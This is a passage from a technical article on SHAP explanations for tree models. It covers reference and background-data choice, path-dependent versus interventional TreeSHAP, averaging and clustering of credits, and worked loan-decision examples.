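The printed credits for all passengers are 0.385 and −0.145, not 0.375 and −0.125. If the program uses all 40,000 passengers, chance differences in how common the four kinds of passenger are can't explain this, because they would typically change the credit for sex by about 0.001, and the gap is 0.02.

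The program uses only 100 of the background rows. According to SHAP's documentation, the library uses at most 100 by default and draws a sample from any larger set. The sampling function uses a fixed random seed by default, so running the example again produces the same credits, which can make them look exact.

Readers can work out who was in the sample from the printed numbers. Each adult woman contributes −0.5 to the total for sex, so an average of −0.145 over 100 passengers means that the sample had 29 adult women. For age to average 0.385, it must also have had 24 adult men. That leaves 76 survivors, which matches the printed average score of 0.76. Similarly, the credits of ±0.14 against survivors imply a sample with 28 adult women, compared with an expected 33 or so.

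People who work on the SHAP library have disagreed about whether its tree explainer samples the background data. In a discussion of a proposed warning message, a user reported tracing the sampling step in the explainer's code. CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, replied that the tree explainer shouldn't sample the data. The printed credits support the user's report. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library began logging a message about sampling in May 2026. SHAP's guide to the tree explainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. In this example, the typical error in the credit for sex is about 0.02 with 100 rows and 0.007 with 1,000.

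An error of 0.02 doesn't change the order of the two features here, but with more features it can. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* on Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset with ten features. They explained 9,000 borrowers five times each, using the same model but drawing 100 new references every time. For a neural network, the feature with the largest credit differed in 42.9% of the pairs of explanations for the same borrower. Their calculation covered every subset of the ten features, so the random choice of references is the likely cause.

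Hwang and colleagues also tested a single decision tree, comparing its top three features when the background set was small with those when it was all 36,000 training borrowers. With random sets of 100 real borrowers, the difference exceeded a threshold, which they set using randomly perturbed rankings, in 6% of comparisons. With 100 artificial borrowers that summarised clusters in the data, it exceeded the threshold in 89%. They don't treat this as an error in the calculation, because a different background set defines different Shapley values.

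### Comparing inputs with equal scores

The boy and the adult woman both score 1, so the credits must add up to zero. Each credit can still be nonzero, and here they are +0.5 and −0.5.

In a single tree, a feature can get nonzero credit only if the input and the reference reach different leaves. If they reach the same leaf, both pass every test on the path to it. A hybrid takes each feature's value from one of the two, so it passes those tests too and reaches the same leaf. All hybrids then have the same score, so every credit is zero.

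The four leaves of the loan tree have different scores, so applicants with equal scores always share a leaf. If the lender instead explains the decision, scoring every approval as 1 and every rejection as 0, applicants in different leaves can have equal scores. A and B then both score 1, A because of a high income with low debt and B because of a long time in the job. With B as the explained input and A as the reference, income gets −0.5 and years gets +0.5. B's lower income would have led to rejection if B had been in the job for only 2 years, as A has, but B's longer time in the job makes up for it.

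These credits show that the two applicants were approved for different reasons, which we can't tell from the scores alone. Treating income and years as one feature would hide this, because switching both together turns one approved applicant into the other and gives a credit of zero. In an ensemble, inputs with the same total score often reach different leaves in many of the trees, so credits that cancel are probably common.

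Reporting each feature's share of the gap is also misleading when credits have opposite signs. With the original scores, the reference with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 50 and 8 years in the job scores 0.2 more than the explained applicant. Years gets −0.25 and income gets +0.05, so their shares of the gap would be 125% and −25%. Such percentages can grow as the two scores get closer, and they are undefined when the scores are equal.

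## How does this differ from the usual feature scores for trees?

The usual feature scores for trees don't require choosing a reference input. Four are common: importance by split gain, the list of tests on the input's path, the Saabas method, and path-dependent TreeSHAP. The list of tests doesn't compare scores, while the other three compare them with averages over the training data.

### Importance by gain

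A feature's gain is the total reduction in training error from the tests that use it. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) trace the measure to 1984 and note that it is widely used to select features.

To calculate gain for the loan tree, suppose each of the 100 training applicants has an outcome of 1 if they repaid a loan and 0 if they did not. Each leaf's score is the average outcome of its applicants, and the lender measures error by squared differences. Without any tests, the tree would predict the overall average, 0.48, for everyone. The income test splits the applicants into 50 with an average of 0.30 and 50 with an average of 0.66. This moves everyone's prediction by 0.18, which reduces the total squared error by 100 × 0.18² = 3.24. The same calculation gives a reduction of 3.00 for the tenure test and 4.32 for the debt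 test.

Debt is the most important feature by gain, with 41% of the total, followed by income with 31% and years in the job with 28%. These figures come from comparing the tree with a smaller tree that lacks the test in question, and they are the same for every applicant. They could help a lender decide which information is worth collecting, but they can't explain an individual rejection. The tree doesn't test debt on the rejected applicant's path, although debt has the highest gain.

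### Credits along the path

A list of the tests on the applicant's path shows how the applicant reached the 0.1 leaf, but not how much each test mattered.

The Saabas method, named after its author, gives a number to each feature tested on the input's path through the tree. Every test and leaf has an average score, taken over the training applicants who reached it. The method follows the input down its path and credits each change in this average to the feature just tested.

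| Point on the path | Training applicants | Average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | 100 | 0.48 | |
| after the income test | 50 | 0.30 | income −0.18 |
| after the tenure test | 30 | 0.10 | years −0.20 |

Debt gets 0 because it isn't on the path. The credits sum to −0.38, the difference between the applicant's score and the overall average. PyPI's *Package for interpreting scikit-learn's tree based model predictions* describes the general form of a prediction as a bias, here 0.48, plus one contribution per feature.

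In the table, the credit for income implicitly compares low-income applicants with all applicants, while the credit for tenure compares low-income applicants who are new in their jobs with all low-income applicants. If the tree had tested tenure first, both comparisons would have been different.

*Explainable AI for Trees* shows that the Saabas method is the Shapley calculation with only one order of features, the order in which the path tests them. This favours the later tests. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if four yes-or-no features are all "yes" and 0 otherwise, and all combinations of answers are equally common. For an input with four "yes" answers, the average output starts at 1/16 and doubles at every test. The credits are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last feature gets eight times as much as the first, although all four play the same part in the rule. The SHAP library still offers the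 method as a fast approximation, but its documentation warns that the method puts too much weight on the lower tests.

Lundberg and colleagues give an example in which a feature becomes more important to a model while its score falls. Two trees predict a patient's risk of a disease from fever and cough, with the four combinations equally common. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second tree adds 10 to the risk of every patient with a cough and tests cough first instead of fever.

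| Tree | Average risk | Risk with both symptoms | Cough's share of gain | Saabas credit for cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 20 | 80 | 67% | +40 |
| second | 25 | 90 | 44% | +25 |

Cough matters more in the second tree, but both measures score it lower than in the first tree, and lower than fever, because it has moved up to the root. So neither measure reliably shows which of two features matters more.

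### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues proposed path-dependent TreeSHAP to remove this dependence on a single order. It uses the Shapley formula, which averages over all orders of features. To handle features that are still missing, it uses the training counts stored in the tree rather than values from a reference input. At a test on a known feature, it takes the same branch as the explained input. At a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way.

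For the rejected applicant, this gives a score for each set of known features.

| Known features | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | average of all 100 training applicants | 0.48 |
| income | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| debt | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.30 |
| years | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.66 | 0.38 |
| income and debt | as for income alone | 0.30 |
| income and years | the applicant's own leaf | 0.10 |
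| debt and years | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.20 |
| all three | the applicant's own leaf | 0.10 |

Debt's effects when it becomes known first, after income, after years, and last then give

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac13(0.30-0.48)+\tfrac16(0.30-0.30)+\tfrac16(0.20-0.38)+\tfrac13(0.10-0.10)=-0.09$$

Income gets −0.14 and years in the job −0.15, and the three credits again sum to −0.38. Unlike the Saabas method, this one gives debt some credit, because when income is missing, half of the weight goes to the high-income branch, where a debt ratio of 50 leads to a low score.

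In the fever and cough example, cough's credit rises from 30 in the first tree to 35 in the second, as it should. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online, told them that having both symptoms raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. This is modest evidence for averaging over orders, but not for comparing with the training average, because the question gave participants 20 as the starting point.

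The method is also fast. Lundberg and colleagues reported that it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with ten levels of tests and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used variant of SHAP because of its speed, even though it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

### The same applicant under different scores

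| Score | Measured from | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gain | tree without the test | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| Saabas | training averages along the path | −0.18 | 0 | −0.20 |
| path-dependent TreeSHAP | training average of 0.48 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Shapley value against A | A's score of 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |

Debt ranks first by gain, years in the job ranks first in the next two rows, and income ranks first in the comparison with A. All of these results are calculated correctly. Having only 2 years in the job is a disadvantage compared with the average training applicant, but not compared with A, who also has 2 years.

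A user might try to compare the rejected applicant with A by running path-dependent TreeSHAP on both and subtracting A's credits from the rejected applicant's. A's credits are +0.29 for income, +0.18 for debt and −0.05 for years in the job, and subtracting them gives −0.43, −0.27 and −0.10. These add up to the right total, −0.8, but they assign an eighth of it to years in the job, although both applicants have 2 years. Each applicant's credit compares those 2 years with the tenure of training applicants, and a short tenure lowers the tree's output more at a low income than at a high one, so the two credits don't cancel. To compare two applicants, a program has to use one of them as the reference.

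### Two trees that give the same scores

The training counts also make the credits depend on how a tree arranges its tests.

 

Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output is 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is positive, the output is 1 when $x_1$ is negative and 2 when $x_1$ is positive. One tree tests $x_2$ first and tests $x_1$ only if $x_2$ is positive. The other tests $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ in both branches.

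In their data, both features are negative in 33% of cases and both are positive in 39%. Only $x_1$ is negative in 27%, and only $x_2$ in 1%. When only $x_1$ is negative, the output is 1, which is 0.74 below the average of 1.74. The credits for these cases follow from these numbers.

| Method | First test | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| path-dependent TreeSHAP | $x_2$ | −0.490 | −0.250 |
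| path-dependent TreeSHAP | $x_1$ | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| interventional, with all the data as references | either | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP attributes about two thirds of the shortfall to $x_1$ in one tree and about three fifths of it to $x_2$ in the other. The interventional credits, which average the comparisons with all the reference inputs, are the same for both trees.

The rankings differ because the position of a test determines which training examples the method counts. Suppose that only $x_1$ is known. One tree tests $x_2$ first, so it weights the two branches of that test by their shares of all the data, 34% and 66%. The other tree follows the branch for negative $x_1$ before it reaches the test on $x_2$, so it uses the shares within that branch, 55% and 45%. The score for $x_1$ is 1.35 in the first tree and 1.57 in the second.

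The first tests of the two trees reduce the training error by almost the same amount, so a slight change in the sample could change which tree training produces. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers this way to answer the possible objection that training produces only one tree, so the other is irrelevant.

The loan tree has the same problem. When only income is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP fills in years in the job from the 50 low-income applicants and gets 0.30. An interventional calculation would use the years in the job of all 100 applicants, which the tree doesn't record for the 50 with high incomes. If all 50 high-income applicants had been in their jobs for more than 5 years, the interventional calculation would get 0.45.

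### Filling in missing features by conditioning

Lundberg and colleagues intended the training counts to approximate a conditional calculation, which averages over the cases that share the explained input's known values. An interventional calculation takes the missing values from the references regardless of what is known. Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent TreeSHAP matches neither in general, even with very large datasets.

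Conditioning explains why skill at lifting gets half the credit in Merrick and Taly's hiring example, although the model recommends every man and no one else. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not good at lifting. The average score is 0.9. The man whose score is being explained is good at lifting and scores 1.

Learning that this applicant is male raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Learning only that the applicant is good at lifting does the same, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Whichever fact comes first gets the full 0.1 and the other gets nothing, so each receives 0.05 on average. An interventional calculation draws the missing sex from all applicants, so skill at lifting leaves the average at 0.9 and gets no credit. Merrick and Taly note that the conditional credits would mislead anyone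 checking the model for fairness, since they suggest that the model relies on lifting as much as on sex.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP would not make this particular mistake. A tree for the hiring rule needs only a test for sex, so it contains no information about lifting. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out more generally in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the method can't credit features absent from the trees.

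They also show that conditional credits depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the explanation of the hiring model included a second measure of lifting that always agreed with the first. Any one of the three facts would then raise the expected score to 1, so each would get 0.033. The credit for being male would fall by a third, even though the model had not changed.

Conditional credits are also hard to calculate. Marzouk and colleagues note that computing them exactly is intractable even for a single decision tree. In practice, an analyst has to estimate how the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate affect the credits.

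### The case for conditioning

The main argument for conditioning is that interventional methods evaluate the model on inputs that could not occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third value alone almost always creates an impossible input. The training data contain no such inputs, but the model's outputs for them still affect the credits. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers in risk management have favoured conditioning for this reason, while others favour the interventional approach because conditioning confuses association with causation.

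Conditioning can also reveal proxies. In redlining, lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If a model uses neighbourhood but not race, race gets no interventional credit. This describes the formula accurately but may not satisfy someone investigating discrimination. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that conditioning can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Their linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, yet body mass index receives conditional credit because it is correlated with features in the model. They add that an investigator could also find such proxies by checking correlations directly.

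Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the data, and they test both purposes. For the first, they trained a linear model to predict default on Lending Club loans, then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, in order of the credit assigned to each feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ordered the features by interventional credit than by conditional credit. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional credit is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average.

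For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional credit found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional credit, because conditioning spreads credit to correlated genes that the model left out. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test next. However, a linear model that keeps correlated genes together also spread the credit, without conditioning.

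A rejected applicant wants to know about the lender's model, so these results favour the interventional approach for loan decisions. Comparing with a single reference, such as A, also avoids estimating how income, debt and tenure depend on each other. The objection about impossible inputs still applies to the hybrids.

### What the SHAP library does by default

Users of the SHAP library can get path-dependent credits without knowing they had a choice. Since version 0.47, its tree explainer has defaulted to "auto". According to SHAP's documentation, this setting uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise.

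An analyst who supplies only the loan tree and the rejected applicant would therefore get −0.14 for income, −0.09 for debt and −0.15 for years in the job, measured from 0.48. These credits would compare the applicant with the training data as divided by the tree's tests, a reference the analyst did not choose. If the analyst also supplied A as the only member of the background set, the same default would give the credits from the comparison with A.

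Some explanations require background data. For example, an XGBoost classifier produces log-odds, and the library can explain the corresponding probability only with the interventional method. A lender who wants that explanation has to supply at least one reference input.

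## What is lost when many comparisons are averaged?

If a lender supplies a background set instead of a single reference, the SHAP library reports each feature's average credit over all the comparisons. With A, B and C as the background set, the rejected applicant's credits are as follows.

| Reference | Income | Debt | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
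| C | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| average | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.70 |

The average gives the three features similar credits. It doesn't show that years in the job accounts for none of the difference from A and all of the difference from B. A reader can't tell from the average whether the references differed, because the credits against C alone are similar to it. Averaging only A and B would give −0.25, −0.15 and −0.25, although neither comparison divides the credit among all three features.

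Averaging also has an advantage, because a feature value gets no credit when the explained input and a single reference share it. Chen and colleagues show this with an image classifier. When an image of a black ostrich was compared with an all-black image, the ostrich's dark pixels received almost no credit, even though they are part of what makes it look like an ostrich. With 1,000 random training images as references, those pixels received a large share of the credit.

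### Why the credit against a set is an average

A program can define a single game for the whole background set, in which the value of a group of features is the average score of its hybrids. Merrick and Taly proved that the Shapley values of this game are the averages of the credits against each reference. Let $D$ be a background set of $m$ references and $v_r(S)$ the value $v(S)$ when $r$ is the reference. Their Proposition 1, written for such a set, is

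$$\text{if}\quad v_D(S)=\frac1m\sum_{r\in D}v_r(S),\quad\text{then}\quad \phi_i(v_D)=\frac1m\sum_{r\in D}\phi_i(v_r)$$

The proof takes one line. The Shapley formula multiplies each difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ by a weight $w_S$ that depends only on the number of features, so the weights are the same for every reference and the two sums can change places:

$$\sum_S w_S\,\frac1m\sum_{r\in D}\bigl(v_r(S\cup\{i\})-v_r(S)\bigr)=\frac1m\sum_{r\in D}\,\sum_S w_S\bigl(v_r(S\cup\{i\})-v_r(S)\bigr)$$

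The same argument works if some references count more than others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses such a weighted average over applicants who passed. The argument doesn't apply to conditional credits, because conditioning uses different references for each group of known features.

Anyone with the model and the background set can therefore recover the separate comparisons by running the explanation with one reference at a time.

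### Averaging the inputs instead of the credits

For a linear model, averaging the credits from many comparisons gives the same result as making one comparison with an "average input", whose feature values are the averages of the references' values. If the model multiplies feature $i$ by $\beta_i$, the feature's credit against reference $r$ is $\beta_i(x_i-r_i)$. The average of these credits is $\beta_i(x_i-\bar r_i)$, where $\bar r_i$ is the feature's value in the average input, so it equals the credit against that input.

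Averaging the references into a single input fails for trees because their scores jump at thresholds. The average of A, B and C has an income of 51.7, a debt ratio of 20 and 6 years in the job. It falls in the same cell as C, so comparing with it gives the same credits as comparing with C. Debt has the largest share of those credits, but the smallest share when the lender compares with each reference separately and averages the credits. The totals also differ, because the average input scores 0.9 while the three references score 0.8 on average.

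With only A and B, the average input has an income of 47.5 and exactly 5 years in the job, which puts it in A's cell. Years in the job then gets no credit, and B has no effect on the result. Chen and colleagues point out the same mistake in an earlier method for neural networks, which used the average input as its only reference.

### When credits cancel

Averaging can hide a feature completely if its credits have opposite signs and cancel out. This can't happen with A, B and C, because most of the credits against them are negative and none is positive. Against the reference with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 50 and 8 years in the job, however, income's credit is +0.05. Over five references like this one and one like C, income's average credit would be exactly zero, although its credit is nonzero in all six comparisons.

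Merrick and Taly found a similar case in real data. They trained boosted trees to predict hourly bike rentals from the hour of day, temperature, humidity, season, and whether it was a working day. They explained a prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May by comparing it with the average prediction of 151. They attributed 47 rentals of the difference to temperature, 7 to humidity, and only 3 to hour of day.

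The time of day had the largest credit of the five features, ignoring signs, in over 60% of the single comparisons, but its average credit was small. This is probably because 9 p.m. is busier than the middle of the night and quieter than the rush hour, so its credit is strongly positive against some references and strongly negative against others, and these mostly cancel in the average.

### Sampling error and real variation

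A program that uses a random sample of references only estimates the average over the whole population. Because this average is a mean of separate credits, the usual formula for the uncertainty of a mean applies. For feature $i$, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\phi_i\pm\frac{1.96\,s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average credit in the sample, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the credits across references, and $m$ is the number of references. For trees, each single comparison is exact, so the choice of references is the only source of sampling error. For methods that also sample the order of switching, Merrick and Taly derive an interval of the same form that covers both sources, as long as the estimates are unbiased and the two samples are independent.

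In the bike example, hour of day had an average credit of −10 over 100 random references, with an interval from −36 to 15. The sample was too small to show whether the average was positive or negative. With the full test set, which covers a whole year of hours, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. More references narrow the interval because the formula divides by $\sqrt m$, but they don't reduce the standard deviation. Using the full test set made the interval ten times narrower, but the credits in single comparisons still varied by more than 100 rentals around an average of about 3.

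In the loan tree, suppose that a third of a large population of applicants resemble A, a third resemble B and a third resemble C. With a random sample of 300 applicants, the interval for debt's average credit would typically be −0.20 ± 0.016, and with 30,000 it would be ten times narrower. But no single comparison would give −0.20, because debt's credit is −0.30 against two thirds of the applicants and 0 against the rest.

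A better method could not remove this variation, because it isn't an error. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which a model multiplies two features and the explained input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature receives half of the credit, while with (1, 0) the second feature receives all of it. Both results are correct because each explains the output relative to a different reference.

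A confidence interval doesn't show whether the average is a good summary of the individual credits. Merrick and Taly recommend checking this by plotting the credits and measuring their spread, for example with the variance or the interquartile range (the range of the middle half).

### Grouping similar comparisons

An analyst can sort the comparisons into groups with similar credits and report an average for each group instead of one overall average. Merrick and Taly did this with k-means clustering, treating the list of credits from each comparison as a point. K-means divides the points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to the average of its cluster. References in the same cluster therefore lead to similar explanations, even if the references look different.

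They applied the method to a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The person whose score they explained had an unusually long education, but the model gave that person a score of only about 0.06.

| | All references | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references | 100% | 10.2% | 55.3% | 4.4% | 28.0% | 2.1% |
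| Average score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Credit for marital status | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Credit for capital gain | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Credit for education | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.47 |
| Credit for relationship | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Credit for age | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

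More than half of the references are in cluster 2. They score about as low as the explained person, so there is almost no difference to explain, and including them pulls every average towards zero. Without them, the average credit for marital status would be about −0.21 instead of −0.10.

The small average for capital gain comes almost entirely from cluster 3. People in this cluster had large capital gains, which pushed their scores close to 1. Over 90% of people in the data had none, so the feature makes no difference in most comparisons and a very large one in a few.

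Education's average credit is −0.01 because credits with opposite signs nearly cancel. The explained person's education raises the score relative to cluster 4 and lowers it relative to clusters 1 and 5. The negative credits are surprising for someone with so much education, but perhaps the references in those clusters had even more.

Clustering the bike comparisons in the same way shows how the credits for hour of day cancel. In one cluster, with 28% of the references, the average prediction is 28 rentals and the credit for hour is +140. In another, with 11%, the average prediction is 375 and the credit is −247. Over all five clusters, weighted by size, the positive credits add about 49 to the average and the negative ones subtract about 46.

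Merrick and Taly chose five clusters arbitrarily. With one cluster, the method gives the ordinary average, and with as many clusters as references, it keeps every comparison separate. Choosing a number of clusters is unnecessary for a small tree, because references in the same cell of its grid always give the same credits. The loan tree has eight cells, which produce only six different sets of credits for the rejected applicant. The lender could print all six, with the number of references that produce each.

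### How explanations change between runs

Sampling error also affects the rankings that people read. Hwang and colleagues ran the repeated-explanation test described earlier on four datasets (two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes) and compared the five runs for each input in pairs. They trained single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models and two kinds of neural network.

The credits changed little, but the rankings often changed. For one of the neural networks, the three features with the largest credits differed in 24% to 49% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. This is probably because many features have almost equal credits, so small changes can swap their places.

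In an extreme case from the German Credit dataset, the network gave one applicant a 94% probability of bad credit risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

These figures come from general-purpose methods, not from TreeSHAP, and part of the instability wouldn't occur in exact calculations on trees. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which the method used at most 1,024. Even with all 790 training applicants as references, the top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of the pairs for most ways of choosing references. The diabetes dataset has only eight features, so the method could use every subset. With all 313 training patients as references, the disagreement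 fell to practically zero.

On the larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, using more references helped, but slowly. For the same type of neural network, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 references to 19% with 1,600.

Compressing the data into a small background set can also make explanations more stable. K-means can do this if it clusters the references' features instead of their credits. Hwang and colleagues used 100 cluster centres as artificial borrowers, and repeated runs gave very similar explanations. But these explanations were often far from those based on all the training borrowers. Across the five types of model, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons with the full set.

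For the single decision tree, selecting real borrowers to match the distribution of the full data gave a figure of 16%, compared with the 6% for random borrowers and 89% for cluster centres reported earlier. Cluster centres probably do badly for the same reason as the average input: averaging can move a value across a threshold and so change the path through the tree.

Feature rankings for a whole dataset are more stable than those for one input. They are usually calculated by averaging the absolute values of each feature's credits over many explained inputs. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) calculated such rankings for models of a slag-based alternative to cement, with background sets of 50 to 200 and ten random splits of the data. The rankings hardly changed with the size of the background set.

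*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) develops confidence intervals for dataset-wide scores of this kind. These intervals differ from the one for a single input's average credit. Credits can still cancel in dataset-wide scores, because analysts take absolute values only after averaging over the references. The 9 p.m. prediction would therefore add only 3 to the total for hour of day.

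### Large background sets at low cost

The main reason for using only 100 references is the amount of computation. The SHAP library compares every explained input with every reference, so the computation grows with the product of the number of inputs and the number of references. Nadel and Wettenstein developed an algorithm for trees, WOODELF, whose computation grows with the sum of the two numbers.

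For each leaf, WOODELF counts how many references have each pattern of passed and failed tests on the path, and calculates the credits once per pattern. At the loan tree's 0.9 leaf, A and C pass both the income and debt tests, B passes only the debt test, and the rejected applicant fails both. The pattern shared by A and C gives income and debt −0.45 each. B's pattern gives them no credit, because neither B nor the rejected applicant passes the income test. Two thirds of the references have the first pattern, so the leaf contributes −0.30 to each feature's average credit. This leaf has only four possible patterns, even with three million references.

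Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on network intrusion data, comparing about 3 million explained rows with 4.9 million references for a model of 100 trees, each with up to six levels of tests. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and they estimated that the SHAP library would take 8 years.

Deep trees are harder because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of tests on a path. For each test, WOODELF must handle three cases: both inputs pass, only the explained input passes, or only the reference passes. With 12 different features on a path, there are $3^{12}$, or about 531,000, combinations. In WOODELF-HD, Wettenstein and colleagues reduced this number by showing that the credits for the case where both inputs pass equal the sum of the credits for the other two cases, so the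 program only needs to store $2^{12}$, or 4,096, combinations for each feature.

On fraud data with about 472,000 references, this cut the time for trees of depth 12 from 58 minutes to 104 seconds. WOODELF-HD also handled trees of depth 21 in 3 hours, while WOODELF ran out of memory beyond depth 15. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with depth, and Wettenstein and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can avoid this while keeping computation proportional to the sum.

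These algorithms can almost eliminate sampling error, but they produce only the averages. They count patterns separately at each leaf without recording which reference had which pattern at the other leaves, so the spread of the credits can't be recovered from the counts. This matters less when explaining only one decision. The estimate of 8 years for the SHAP library is for explaining 3 million rows, which is about a minute and a half per row. In that time, a lender could compare one rejected applicant with all 4.9 million references separately and keep every result.

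## Which reference should be chosen?

Herren and colleagues note that everyone who computes Shapley values for a model chooses references, even if only by accepting a library's default. Researchers disagree about which references to choose. The main proposals are a conventional input such as zero or the mean, a neutral point on the boundary between two decisions, inputs that receive the model's typical prediction, and a group named in the user's question.

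For the rejected loan applicant, the choice determines whether debt matters at all.

| References | Average score | Gap to explain | Debt's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| an applicant with zero for every feature | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| an applicant with the best possible values | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| the 20 training applicants who only just passed | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 25 training applicants with scores near the average | 0.48 | −0.38 | 0 |
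| all 100 training applicants | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| the 50 approved training applicants | 0.78 | −0.68 | −0.18 |

Debt gets −0.30 against any reference with a high income and low debt, and 0 against all others. Its average credit therefore depends only on the share of references in the 0.9 leaf.

### Zero, the mean and other conventional points

Setting every feature to zero is simple, but it describes a particular input, even though it seems to represent the absence of information. In the loan tree, that input is an applicant with no income, no debt and a new job. This applicant scores 0.1 and reaches the same leaf as the rejected applicant, so every credit is zero.

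The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and sex, in which being female adds 10 to the output. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, a man gets a credit of 0 for his sex against the zero reference. If men are coded as 1 instead, and the model is rewritten to give everyone the same output, his credit becomes −10. Both credits are correct, but the zero reference is a man in the first coding and a woman in the second.

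*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for features that record whether something is present. Against a zero reference, an absent item never gets credit, even if its absence decided the outcome. One remedy is to use the observation furthest from the explained input as the reference, so that the two differ in as many ways as possible. Izzo and colleagues reject this because the reference then depends on the dataset in a way that makes the explanations incoherent.

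Using the mean as the reference avoids the coding problem in a linear model. If half of the people in the data are women, the man's credit for sex is −5 in either coding. But Chen and colleagues warn that any single reference can bias the explanation of a non-linear model. In a tree, the mean has the threshold problem described earlier. A test on a 0-or-1 column usually has its threshold at 0.5, so the mean input would follow the branch for women if 51% of the people in the data were women, and the branch for men if 49% were.

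The median has a similar weakness when it lies near a threshold. Half of the training applicants earn 40 or less, and the median income is midway between the 50th and 51st incomes. If these are 38 and 44, the median is 41 and the reference goes to the debt test. If they are 38 and 41, the median is 39.5 and the reference goes to the tenure test. Medians calculated separately for each feature may also not describe any real person.

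Lenders often choose a more favourable point. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the reference is commonly given a value at or near the maximum for each feature where high values are good. They consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. In the loan tree, an applicant with a very high income, no debt and a long time in the job falls in the same cell as C, so all three features get credit. Comparison with such a reference shows every way an applicant falls short of the ideal, including ways that many approved applicants share.

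*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the credit each feature receives. For an image classifier, a black image may plausibly represent the absence of input, but a loan applicant has no equivalent.

### A neutral point on the decision boundary

Izzo and colleagues define neutrality by how people use the model. If a lender approves applicants above a certain score and rejects those below it, that score is neutral because it favours neither decision. They propose a reference that receives exactly this score, so that the credits add up to the difference between the explained input's score and the threshold.

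Many inputs can have the neutral score. To choose among them, Izzo and colleagues require every feature to be equally favourable relative to the data. Let $Q_j(p)$ be the value of feature $j$ that a fraction $p$ of the data lies below. The candidate references are

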